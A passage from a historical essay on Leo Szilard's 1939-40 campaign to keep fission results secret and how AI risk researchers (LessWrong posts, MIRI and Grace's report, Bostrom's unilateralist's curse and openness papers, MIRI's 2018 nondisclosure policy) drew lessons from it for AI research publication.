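| Neptunium | Published, June 1940 | German physicists, by May 1941 | Secrecy would have gained little; the Soviets made no use of the letter until 1943 |
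| Plutonium as an explosive | Withheld, May 1940 | Germany, July 1940 or 1941; Britain, early 1941; the Soviets by spying, 1943 | Seven weeks to a year and a half for Germany and up to three years for the Soviets in having the idea; little or none in building a bomb |

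## How AI risk researchers took up the case, 2013 to 2015

Historians have mainly studied how Szilard's secrecy affected the race for the bomb. In 2013, people who worried about AI began to use his case to ask more generally whether anyone had ever foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and done something useful about it. They asked because some of them were already working on the safety of AI systems that they thought might not exist until the second half of the century. If every earlier attempt of this kind had failed, theirs would probably fail too. Szilard looked like an exception, since he had tried to patent the chain reaction eleven years before the first bomb.

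### The discussions on LessWrong

Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. In *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, Kaj Sotala (2013) described scientists who worried about how others would use their work. Leonardo da Vinci would not publish his plans for submarines. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson destroyed unpublished research after learning that the military wanted it for spreading poison gas. Sotala covered Szilard's patent, his part in the letter to Roosevelt and his 1945 petition against using the bomb on Japan, but left out his secrecy campaign of 1939 and 1940, which was the largest attempt by any of these scientists to keep research from spreading.

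A reader supplied it in the comments, citing the Szilard biography *Genius in the Shadows*. The reader also claimed that the Germans noticed when journals stopped publishing fission research. There is little sign of this, and the reader may have been thinking of the Soviet physicist Flerov. The reader further claimed that Szilard's secrecy about the chain reaction had deprived him of helpers between 1934 and 1940, which slowed everyone down, not only Germany. But Szilard had told several leading British physicists about his ideas, and they turned him down because they thought the reaction would not work.

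Many readers took the post as an argument for secrecy, and some objected strongly. Sotala cut a mention in the opening of hiding one's work and added a paragraph saying that the post did not recommend any particular approach, but the argument continued. One critic argued that somebody else would soon repeat any concealed discovery, so if conscientious scientists stopped, only less conscientious ones would carry on. The critic also suspected that the post was meant to excuse MIRI, until recently called the Singularity Institute, for publishing so little research. British physicists had been similarly suspicious of Szilard's motives when he took out patents.

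Another reader argued that scientists must publish dangerous techniques, or people who don't know the danger will rediscover them and get hurt. The reader's example was dimethylmercury, a compound so poisonous that chemists need to know about it. This is a good argument about accidents, where a warning protects whoever reads it. It doesn't apply as well to fission, because Szilard feared people who would build a bomb on purpose, and the same information would have helped them.

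A third reader proposed weighing the harm a discovery could do against the amount of work under way in the field. A secret may last for decades if few people are working on the subject, but if many are, somebody will find the result anyway, and it is better to publish and get people talking about the risk. Szilard should have let the neutron results be published under this rule, because laboratories in several countries were pursuing them early in 1939. But the rule leaves out timing, and someone else in the discussion pointed out that even a few years' delay can make a big difference in the middle of a major war.

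Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, was more concerned with governments. His *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013) set out an argument for optimism that he credited mainly to the researcher Carl Shulman. According to this argument, visible signs would probably come before human-level AI, because progress in most areas of computing is gradual. Political and business leaders would then take precautions, because their own lives would be at stake, and those precautions would be enough. Muehlhauser doubted each step. He put the chance of no visible signs at more than 10 per cent, noted that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their precautions to fall short. In a follow-up that June, *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered the earlier title's question with "probably not".

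He asked readers for historical comparisons and listed nuclear weapons as his first suggestion. From that September he also listened to audiobooks and posted passages from them under the original post. Several came from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, including accounts of the evening in Princeton when Bohr argued against secrecy and the meeting at which an Army officer answered a request for research money with a tirade. In one passage Szilard recalls that most scientists' real fear is making fools of themselves, and that Einstein was willing to raise the alarm because he did not have this fear. In another, Wigner says that he and his friends hoped atomic weapons would force nations to accept a common authority over their armies, which suggests they wanted more from the American project than to get ahead of Germany.

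Muehlhauser said he was only collecting these passages and had not analysed them. The events of 1939 could support either answer to his question. Newspapers reported fission within weeks of its discovery, so governments had a visible sign. The British quickly tried to buy up uranium, but officials in Washington were much slower to provide money.

### Sinick's first verdict

That summer Muehlhauser asked Jonah Sinick, who had done research for the charity evaluator GiveWell, to develop an objection to MIRI's own work as strongly as possible. In *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Sinick (2013) described the objection that, even if advanced AI was fairly likely to arrive later in the century, it was hard to see how anyone could know what to do about it so far ahead. A narrowly aimed measure might have no lasting effect, miss its target or backfire. It might be wiser to improve institutions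 in general, so that they could handle whatever crisis came. Sinick and Muehlhauser listed eleven possible precedents, including Szilard's attempt to keep his patent secret from Germany.

Sinick soon dropped the Szilard case. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) quotes his reasons. He thought it was obvious that anything producing a huge amount of concentrated energy could be used to destroy, and that a Jewish refugee would not want the Nazis to have it. He would have been more impressed if Szilard had filed the patent years before the Nazis took power.

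Sinick was right that the danger followed easily from the chain reaction, but the difficult part was predicting the chain reaction itself, because in 1934 nobody knew of a process that could produce one. He also assumed that Szilard had been thinking mainly of Germany. Wellerstein later told Grace that in 1933 and 1934 Szilard was less concerned about the Germans than he was in 1939, when war was close, and probably did not believe that anyone else was working on his idea.

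Sinick had another reason for setting aside most cases of scientists who hid their discoveries. He thought science and technology had become so efficient that concealment rarely delayed progress for very long. The delays of 1940 more or less fit this, since the longest were about three years. Three years may well be negligible to someone asking how to influence events decades away, but Szilard was trying to affect a war that lasted less than six.

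### Grace's report

MIRI returned to Szilard two years later, when it published Katja Grace's 72-page *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*. Others had cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a highly disruptive technology and reduced its risk. According to MIRI, Grace set out to check whether this story was true and whether it held any lessons for advanced AI. She used primary and secondary sources and conducted two interviews, one with Wellerstein.

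The Szilard study was one of a pair. The other concerned a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Grace (2015) explains in *The Asilomar Conference* that she based her list of six characteristics to look for on a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell about what made work on AI safety look unpromising to him. The danger is unlike earlier ones, leading scientists are not very concerned about it, and the prediction is complicated. The proposed measures are useful only against that danger, there is little feedback on whether they are working, and they begin at least fifteen years before the danger is expected. An effort that had all six characteristics and still succeeded would give people working on AI safety some grounds for hope.

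AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), part of the same line of research, drew on Grace's report to compare Szilard's efforts with this list. It called the patent a "reasonably good example" and said that most of the details also applied to the secrecy of 1939 and 1940, because the danger was the same. However, much else had changed by 1939. In the table below, the middle column gives AI Impacts' judgments of the patent, and the last column applies the same tests to the later campaign.

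| Characteristic | Secret patent, 1934 to 1936 | Secrecy campaign, 1939 to 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger unlike earlier ones | Fairly | Fairly |
| Little concern among leading scientists | Most were uninterested for at least five years | Mixed: Fermi and Bohr had doubts, while Blackett, Cockcroft and Tuve agreed to help |
| Complicated prediction | Yes, with much of the physics still unknown | Less so after the discovery of fission and its neutrons |
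| Measure useful only against this danger | Mostly, though it might have encouraged research in Britain | Yes |
| Little feedback | Probably, because the danger was likely to arrive abruptly | No: Szilard heard objections within weeks and changed his terms |
| Begun fifteen years ahead | Plausibly, though the bomb came after eleven | No: the bomb came about six years later, and Szilard feared its use in the coming war |

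AI Impacts thought it plausible that even the later campaign began fifteen years before Szilard expected the danger. This is hard to believe, because he was cabling Paris about Hitler in the spring of 1939. The patent is much closer to what AI safety researchers were attempting in 2015, and it achieved almost nothing. The secrecy of 1940 kept real results out of print, but by then the reaction and the enemy were known, and Szilard's colleagues could quickly tell him what they would accept. His career is therefore little encouragement to anyone hoping to reduce a danger that is decades away and that most experts doubt.

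### The findings on prediction and secrecy

MIRI published Grace's main conclusions with a warning that they "have not been separately vetted". The Future of Life Institute, which also works on risks from AI, reposted MIRI's summary in November 2015 and kept the warning. The conclusions are best read as one researcher's careful judgment.

Grace's first conclusion was that Szilard had made several important predictions that came true. He had foreseen that a nuclear chain reaction could work, that it might yield bombs thousands of times as powerful as any then in use, and that these weapons could be critical in the conflict with Germany. He made the first two predictions by the mid-1930s and the third as war approached. The third is true only in the sense that such bombs might have mattered, because Germany surrendered before anyone had one.

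In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein was much more reserved about the early predictions, saying that the patent application looks visionary only "if you filter out all of the wrong and confused parts". The disagreement is partly about what counts as a good prediction. Szilard correctly predicted that a neutron chain reaction was possible but was wrong about almost everything that would cause one. People who want to know whether foresight can guide action today need to know how well founded a prediction was, because they can't rely on lucky guesses.

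Grace thought that the patent had failed but that Szilard's other efforts at secrecy had been more successful, because they led physicists to withhold many sensitive results and seem to have encouraged further secrecy. She concluded that these efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation" but may not have made much difference.

Grace could consistently hold both views, because "in expectation" means on average, weighting each possible outcome by its likelihood. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1940 there was a one in ten chance that Germany would make a serious attempt at a bomb, and that secrecy would have delayed such an attempt by a year. The expected delay is then about five weeks, even though there is a nine in ten chance that secrecy achieves nothing. Grace thought secrecy may have mattered little because the German project ended up far behind for unrelated reasons.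 The shortages of staff and money described earlier support this, whatever one thinks about the graphite.

The average is the fairer test of Szilard's decision, because he could not know in 1940 how the German project would turn out. It is a weaker test of whether he actually reduced the danger. In her study of Asilomar, Grace looked separately at how accurate the predictions were, how reasonable they had been at the time, how promising the plan was beforehand, whether it actually helped, and how much good it would have done had the danger been as great as people feared. Szilard's campaign does well on most of these questions but worst on whether it helped, which is what people usually mean when they call him a success.

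### Whether the effort ended with Joliot

MIRI's summary describes Szilard's success in getting results withheld, then says that "this effort largely ended" when Joliot declined to suppress his paper in April 1939. That is hard to reconcile with the events of 1940. The four important results that Szilard and his colleagues are known to have held back all date from that year, as does the committee under Breit that nearly stopped American publication on fission.

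Grace knew about the campaign's progress in 1940. AI Impacts, citing her report, says that by May of that year physicists across the United States knew Szilard as the leading proponent of secrecy about fission, and that he and his friends had persuaded many key scientists and journal editors. The sentence in the summary makes sense if "this effort" means the attempt at an agreement among physicists in several countries. That attempt ended with Joliot, and nobody revived it. But the sentence is wrong as a description of Szilard's whole campaign.

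If the campaign ended in April 1939, it suggests that one laboratory's refusal is enough to defeat voluntary secrecy. A reader who saw only the summary would probably draw that lesson. The events of 1940, however, suggest that a failed agreement can prepare people for a later one, at least if circumstances change as drastically as they did when war broke out.

Wellerstein put more weight on the second, because he thought the failed attempt of 1939 had led to the review of publications that followed. He told Grace that popular accounts concentrate on individuals and their ideas, while scholars pay more attention to the large organisations that produced the results. He found Szilard fun to write about and thought this was one reason people gave Szilard so much credit.

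### The letter to Roosevelt

Wellerstein's emphasis on institutions also shaped his view of the letter that Einstein signed. Grace concluded that the letter alerted Roosevelt and led to the Advisory Committee on Uranium, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of American work on the bomb. Wellerstein argued this to Grace in detail, explaining that the committee's job was to fund experiments that would show whether reactors or bombs were feasible in time for the war, and that by 1941 the Americans thought a bomb would probably take too much effort.

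In 1941 a British committee sent a report to the United States concluding that the Americans could build a bomb without great difficulty, but the chairman of the American committee did not pass it on. A British emissary eventually came to find out what had happened to the report, and he convinced several leading American scientists, above all Vannevar Bush. Bush then took control of fission research away from the American committee. Wellerstein suspected that without Einstein's letter another part of the government, such as the Naval Research Laboratory, would have set up a similar committee anyway, and he doubted that the date of the bomb would have changed much. He called this speculative, and allowed that the committee may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone into different war work. Soon after the interview, in blog posts of May and June 2014, he asked whether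 Szilard had been a visionary or a crank and whether there would have been a bomb without Einstein.

The same reasoning can be applied to Szilard's campaign for secrecy, although Wellerstein did not do so in the interview. Physicists in Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, without needing Szilard to persuade them. In the United States, Bush's NDRC adopted military rules for secret documents in August 1940, about two months after Breit's committee began work. Even if Szilard had never called for secrecy, American fission research would very likely have disappeared from the journals by the end of that year.

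Szilard's personal contribution therefore came mostly in the first half of 1940, before any American authority had acted. This period was short but important because it included Fermi and Anderson's measurement of carbon and Turner's letter on plutonium. Breit might also not have proposed a committee in time without his conversations with Szilard and Wigner. This was still a smaller achievement than founding the institutions of nuclear secrecy. Wellerstein said his interpretations were stronger than those in most histories, though he did not expect serious historians to find them very controversial.

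### Learning from a famous case

When Sinick posted his list of precedents in 2013, readers quickly objected to how the cases had been selected. One pointed out under *Can we know what to do about AI?* that many of the cases were known because somebody had been right or had made a difference, so the proportion of successes on the list was almost meaningless. Another compared such lists to choosing ten coin flips that came up heads and then marvelling at them. Sinick replied that "meaningless" was too strong and that he and Muehlhauser were not simply counting successes.

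Grace's cases have the same weakness, because MIRI chose both Szilard and Asilomar after others had cited them as successes. Researchers can't tell from either study how often early action works. To find out, they would also need to study warnings that came to nothing, including those from people as confident as Szilard about physics that turned out to be wrong, but hardly anyone writes the history of such warnings.

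Selection can hide successes as well. A reader of Sotala's post observed that nobody will ever hear about a dangerous discovery if scientists conceal it completely. Napier, the inventor of logarithms, kept his design for a better cannon to himself. We would know if he had built it, but we don't know how long his silence delayed such a weapon. We know about the secrecy of 1940 mainly because the physicists always intended to publish the papers after the war. A list of famous cases therefore leaves out both forgotten failures and secrets that never came out, and it is hard to say which omission matters more.

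If people choose Szilard because he seems to be one of the best examples of successful foresight, and a close look shows that he achieved less than they thought, that is some evidence against the idea that such foresight often works. Grace's findings have roughly this effect. The patent did nothing, the letter did less than most people think, and the secrecy may not have affected the outcome. But this is one person's career, and other well-known cases might show more success.

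Grace describes how a committee under the biologist Paul Berg called in July 1974 for a voluntary halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Some scientists disagreed, but all of them complied. Berg may have succeeded where Szilard had failed in 1939 because his committee acted for the National Academy of Sciences and made its appeal in public, whereas Szilard had no official standing and worked through private letters. But the biologists were also giving up the experiments only until the Asilomar conference seven months later, and no war was approaching. Any of these differences could be the important one, and two cases are too few to tell which.

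Ord, who thanked Grace for her help with his own study of the bomb, suggests treating the bomb's history as a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land rather than as a map. Used this way, the case can point to problems that a plan for AI might overlook, such as Joliot's doubt that the other laboratories would keep their word, but it cannot show how likely those problems are.

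## Models of unilateral action and openness, 2016 to 2017

Physicists in America, Britain and Denmark were willing to support the 1939 scheme, but one refusal from Paris was enough to end it. One general explanation is that the more teams can publish a result, the more likely it is that at least one will. Another is that a team that would gladly keep quiet if everyone else did may still publish if it doubts the others. If the problem is the number of teams, scientists should pool their judgement before anyone acts, but if it is a lack of trust, they need guarantees and rewards.

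### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains unilateral action by the number of people able to act. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The paper shows that when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, someone will take it more often than the group's pooled judgement would recommend, even if every member cares only about the common good. It calls this the unilateralist's curse.

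Their model has N people considering the same step. The step has a true value, V*, which nobody knows and which does not depend on who takes it. Each person's estimate equals V* plus a random error. The errors are independent of one another and as likely to be too high as too low. Anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If the step is in fact harmful, each person has some chance p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that all N hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

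P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose five teams have a result that would be better kept secret, and each has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging this and publishing. The probability that all five stay silent is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so at least one publishes about 67 per cent of the time. With two teams the figure is 36 per cent. This happens even though no team is reckless or biased, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic team, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

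One of their historical examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew it in the late 1970s, and each had decided not to reveal it. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the design together and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication would.

Bostrom and colleagues do not discuss Szilard. Their example from 1939 is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in Warsaw who realised that fission released enough neutrons for an explosive chain reaction. They say that Rotblat vowed to tell nobody, changed his mind when war broke out, and started the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues. This account gives him too much credit, since George Thomson had alerted the government months before the war.

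The formula also explains little about Szilard's own scheme. By Weart's count, only Paris and Columbia were measuring the neutrons from fission when the first French note appeared. If each had a 20 per cent chance of misjudging the danger, the secret would have had a 64 per cent chance of surviving. The count may be slightly low. According to the biographical account *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat tested for these neutrons very soon after the discovery of fission and thought the reasoning behind the test "a fairly simple intellectual exercise". Cambridge and Berkeley were also at work by late March, and including them and Rotblat would make five teams. But Cockcroft at Cambridge supported secrecy, and the team that refused was one of the first two.

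A more serious difficulty is that the 20 per cent figure does not fit 1939. The curse describes a group in which most people judge correctly and one optimist acts anyway. In 1939 Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all doubted that secrecy was right or useful. If Rabi was correct, so did everyone in the Columbia group except Szilard. If each team is 70 per cent likely to favour publishing, a single team will probably publish, and the chance that at least one of two will is 91 per cent. Szilard was the outlier, so pooling the physicists' judgements would also have led to publication.

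### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways of doing this.

One option is to share data and reasoning until the disagreement disappears. Sharing them may be impossible if the information itself is the danger, and people often still disagree after a full discussion, as Szilard and Fermi did.

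A team can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone. Before publishing, it supposes that every other team has considered the same result and decided to hold back, and then asks whether it should still publish. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two teams should publish only when its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four teams only when its estimate is above 1. For the harmful result that each of two teams had a 20 per cent chance of misjudging, the 0.54 threshold cuts each team's chance to about 8 per cent and the chance that either publishes from 36 per cent to 16. The extra caution also holds back some good results. If a result is as beneficial as the other was harmful, the chance that either team publishes it falls from 96 per cent to 85.

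The third way is to let someone else decide. A scientist can believe that publication is right and still follow the decision of a vote or an institution, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". If five teams each have a 20 per cent chance of error and take a majority vote, they publish the harmful result about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent if each decides for itself. Letting one arbitrary member, such as the tallest, decide for everyone reduces the figure to 20 per cent.

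Fermi deferred in this way in Washington in March 1939, when he was outvoted two to one and accepted the result. Breit's committee later made deference routine by letting one small group decide for American journals whether to publish. Bostrom and colleagues cite a similar arrangement from 2003, when a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers that might help people make biological weapons.

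A vote requires someone to decide who votes. The simplest option is to include everyone who could take the action, but in 1939 the physicists who could have published would probably have outvoted Szilard. Bostrom and colleagues consider also including everyone the action would affect. Millions of Europeans had an interest in keeping a bomb from Hitler, but nobody could have asked them without publicising the possibility that Szilard wanted to keep secret.

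### Objections to the principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle of conformity, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the opinion of their time. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing. They also worried that conformity would help already powerful groups, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, hold together.

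Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm, and that scholars of the past may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats the historical record as a reason to reject the principle. But the record is weaker evidence about modern science, where, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, researchers win prizes for being original and first. Physicists in 1939 had strong reasons to publish and were not used to deferring to others about it.

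The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people wrongly take the curse for a flaw in any group of independent agents. This is a fair correction, since Bostrom and colleagues show that sufficiently rational people can allow for the curse even without communicating, though they doubt that real people can do the calculation. To set the right threshold, Joliot would have needed to know roughly how many teams had the result and how often they misjudged such things, and he knew neither.

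Stuart Armstrong, also at Oxford, accepted the mathematics but thought that society had often dealt with the problem already. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on for further testing despite the competition, because the later stages are meant to catch such dangers. Armstrong argues that the curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with rare but extreme risks, badly regulated activities and new technologies. He thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, belonged to all three categories.

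In 1939, there was also no official who examined a letter to *Nature* about fission before it appeared, and nobody could withdraw the information afterwards. Armstrong does not mention this case. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a good reason to have something like Breit's committee, even if it does not explain Joliot's refusal well.

### A game of trust and priority

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good and that it makes no difference who takes the step. Neither assumption was true of physicists competing to publish first, but a simple game can include their competition. Neither Weart nor Bostrom and colleagues use this game, and its payoffs are invented for illustration.

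Two laboratories, Paris and Columbia, have the same result, and neither knows what the other will do when it decides whether to publish. The table shows one laboratory's payoffs, which combine the benefit of keeping the result from Germany with the benefit of credit and funding.

| | The other withholds | The other publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Withhold** | 4 | 0 |
| **Publish** | 3 | 2 |

Both laboratories do best if both withhold. A laboratory that withholds alone gets nothing, because the result is public and its rival has the credit. Let q be the chance that the other laboratory withholds. Withholding is then worth 4q on average, and publishing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so withholding is better only if q is more than two thirds. If q is 60 per cent, withholding is worth 2.4 and publishing 2.6, so a laboratory should publish even though it would prefer that both withheld.

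The game fits Joliot's condition that every laboratory must join. In it, the number of laboratories could matter even if none misjudged the danger. Suppose that Joliot had four others to worry about and thought each 90 per cent likely to keep quiet, which is much more confidence than he actually had reason for. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all four would keep quiet was 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent, just below the two thirds he needed.

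Columbia's decision follows from the same payoffs. Once Joliot had refused, Pegram knew that Joliot's group would publish, so withholding was worth 0 to Columbia and publishing was worth 2.

Now suppose a laboratory gains more from publishing alone, because it gets patents and grants as well as the credit. If the payoff rises from 3 to 5, publishing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 3q, which is more than 4q for any probability q. Trust no longer helps, since a laboratory that is certain its rival will stay silent gets 5 by publishing and only 4 by withholding. Both therefore publish and get 2 each, although both would have got 4 by withholding. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

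A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have changed Joliot's mind in the first game, but not in the second. The evidence is mixed on which game was closer to his situation. Joliot's own letter suggests the first, but his colleagues remembered worrying about money, which suggests the second.

### Changing the payoffs

Szilard's terms can be read as attempts to change this game. Dated submissions would have given some credit to a laboratory whose rival published first, so withholding alone might be worth 1 instead of 0. Cooperating laboratories that shared manuscripts could have kept using and correcting one another's work, which might raise the value of joint secrecy from 4 to 5. Financial compensation, which Szilard later suggested to Briggs for young physicists, might add 1 to the value of withholding, whatever the other laboratory did. The table shows how confident a laboratory would then have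 to be that the other would withhold.

| Change | If publishing alone is worth 3 | If publishing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | More than 2/3 | Withholding never pays |
| Dated submissions | More than 1/2 | Withholding never pays |
| Shared manuscripts | More than 1/2 | Withholding never pays |
| Compensation | More than 1/3 | Withholding never pays |
| All three | Any chance above zero | Any chance above zero |

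In the harder game, more than one measure is needed, and all three together are enough. Joliot was offered only the first two. The sizes of these changes are guesses, and the table probably overstates the measures' value to the French, given their worries about leaks and funding.

Szilard's argument to Fermi that Joliot "would have to come around" concerned a different payoff, the one for publishing alone. That payoff would fall if a laboratory that published alone lost access to everyone else's results. A fall from 5 to 3 would turn the second game back into the first, in which trust can work. But the threat was weak because the French did not need Columbia's data.

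Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), propose a modern version of dated submissions for AI laboratories. Researchers with a risky finding would write it up, give it a digital timestamp and store it in an encrypted private repository. They would publish it once another team had published something sufficiently similar, or after a fixed time if they chose. They would include a statement explaining the delay. The paper's historical example is Robert Hooke, who established his priority for the law of springs by publishing it as an anagram.

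Under this plan, a scooped laboratory could respond at once, a point that Szilard's terms had left open. Wasil and colleagues accept that the two papers would probably still share the citations and press coverage, and that someone would have to judge whether the findings were similar enough. The plan could also delay findings that would help with safety.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Szilard wanted to keep secret a few measurements that clearly mattered for a bomb. AI researchers in the mid-2010s faced a broader question, because most of their work had many possible uses. The newly founded OpenAI had openness in its name, and one of its founders, Elon Musk, argued that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described disagreement about openness both among AI safety researchers and outside the field, and noted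 that many people feared a concentration of power.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom tries to work out which kinds of openness would be good for the world. He does not mention Szilard or the physicists of 1939, so any comparison with them goes beyond the paper.

Bostrom favoured nearly every kind of openness in the short term, because free code and published methods let more people use what already exists. He found the effect on progress over a somewhat longer period harder to predict. A general rule requiring openness might discourage companies from investing in research that competitors could copy, but it would also reduce duplicated work. A single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress. Bostrom also observed that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and that this probably matters most to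 the best young researchers. Szilard had faced the same problem with the younger physicists at Columbia.

For the long term, Bostrom considered AI at or above human level and asked how openness would affect two problems: making such systems do what their designers intend, and making sure that whoever controls them uses them for the common good. He worried mainly that openness would make the race to build them closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developer has only a small lead. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer with a two-year lead can take that time and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind a less careful rival. The same applies to a safety method that makes a system slower. Bostrom expected that with enough developers close behind, at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards, an example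 of the unilateralist's curse.

Openness could also prevent a small group from controlling the technology, though this depends on whether ideas or computing power are scarce. Bostrom gives a simple model in which building advanced AI takes several key ideas. Suppose it takes three, and a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding each and so a 0.1 per cent chance of finding them all. Ten researchers working together have a 65 per cent chance of finding each idea and about a 28 per cent chance of finding all three, which makes them about 280 times more likely to succeed than a lone researcher. If openness has already made two of the ideas public, the group's advantage falls to about six and a half times. Secrecy therefore favours large organisations when ideas are scarce, but when computing power is scarce, openness favours whoever can pay for it.

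Bostrom reached different conclusions about different kinds of information:

| Openness about | Possible long-term benefit | Possible long-term harm |
|---|---|---|
| Science and algorithms | A small group is less likely to keep the benefits for itself | A closer race, with less time for safety work |
| Source code | The same, and outsiders can study the systems | The same, and several laboratories may copy one flaw |
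| Safety methods | Outsiders can find mistakes, and every developer can use the methods | Little, unless they also reveal how to build stronger systems |
| Capabilities | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Developers trust one another more | None that Bostrom singles out |

Bostrom thought outside criticism particularly valuable for safety because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Openness about goals matters because developers who expect to share in the benefits even when a rival wins have less to lose by being careful. He suggested that developers could hold stock in one another or run joint research projects. The same reasoning applies in the game of trust, where these arrangements would raise the payoff for withholding alone, as Szilard's dated manuscripts were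 supposed to do.

### Closing later, and the danger of explaining why

Bostrom thought that a project might get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by starting open and closing later, because most of what it published early would have spread anyway by the time the race became dangerous. OpenAI tried something similar on a small scale in 2019, when it delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2.

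Bostrom saw a cost in leaving a laboratory free to close whenever it likes. People who favour openness as a safeguard against monopoly want a promise that the benefits will be shared, and such a laboratory has not made one. It must also recognise when to stop publishing, which McMillan and Abelson failed to do when they published the discovery of neptunium. Wasil and colleagues add that a laboratory can publish later but cannot take a publication back, which is a reason to wait when in doubt.

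Restricting information also helps only if the leading laboratories are fairly responsible, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge. Bostrom notes that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful whether or not they are, so a laboratory could easily use safety to justify secrecy that mainly serves its own interests.

Bostrom's later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) does mention Szilard by name. It describes a hypothetical 1933 in which he discovers how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He could persuade few colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Even a government ban on nuclear physics would probably fail. An opponent might publish the secret to prove that the ban was useless, and spies or scientists abroad would learn it sooner or later.

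The real Szilard faced a much milder form of this dilemma, because nobody could build a bomb just from knowing that one was possible. His letter to Joliot explained the reason for secrecy and revealed little, but it did not address Joliot's doubt that the other laboratories would join.

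## Withheld research in AI, 2018 to 2021

When Bostrom's analysis of openness appeared in 2017, AI researchers still published nearly everything they could. Within two years MIRI had stopped publishing most of its work, and OpenAI had held back a language model for fear of misuse. Neither organisation mentioned Szilard when it announced its decision, although MIRI had published Grace's study of him in 2015.

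### MIRI's policy of 2018

Nate Soares, MIRI's director, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

MIRI was looking for clearer concepts for thinking about advanced AI, and Soares could not tell in advance whether they would help only with safety. He compared them to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic puts upper and lower bounds on each result of a calculation, which shows how large the errors might be but doesn't make computers faster, so nobody could use it to speed up AI. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but modern machine learning grew out of it. If MIRI's ideas were like probability theory, publishing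 them might speed up the development of dangerous systems years later.

McMillan and Abelson published their discovery of neptunium in 1940 because they did not see its connection with fission. An author who withholds only results that look dangerous can easily make the same mistake. MIRI's policy also covered results whose importance nobody had yet recognised. It was closer in this respect to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made new information secret from the start, than to Breit's committee.

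Soares also expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's own research. Its researchers had been shying away from ideas before working out whether they would be safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Soares also expected secrecy to reduce the time they spent explaining half-formed ideas. He compared such ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into a few equations.

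When Szilard told the Senate that secrecy had delayed the bomb, he was complaining about rules that kept people on the same project from talking to one another. MIRI, by contrast, wanted its researchers to talk freely among themselves and keep their ideas from outsiders. It based its claim that secrecy sped up research mainly on reports from its own researchers. It added that many startup founders had found it easier to focus while working in secret, and that solitary or isolated people had often done early scientific work.

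Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get outside criticism, and would have to spend effort keeping secrets. It would also be less able to work with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems. Breit's committee had reduced the last problem by sending withheld papers to a limited number of people in the field. MIRI kept the option of sharing selected findings with groups it trusted, but did not set up a regular procedure for doing so.

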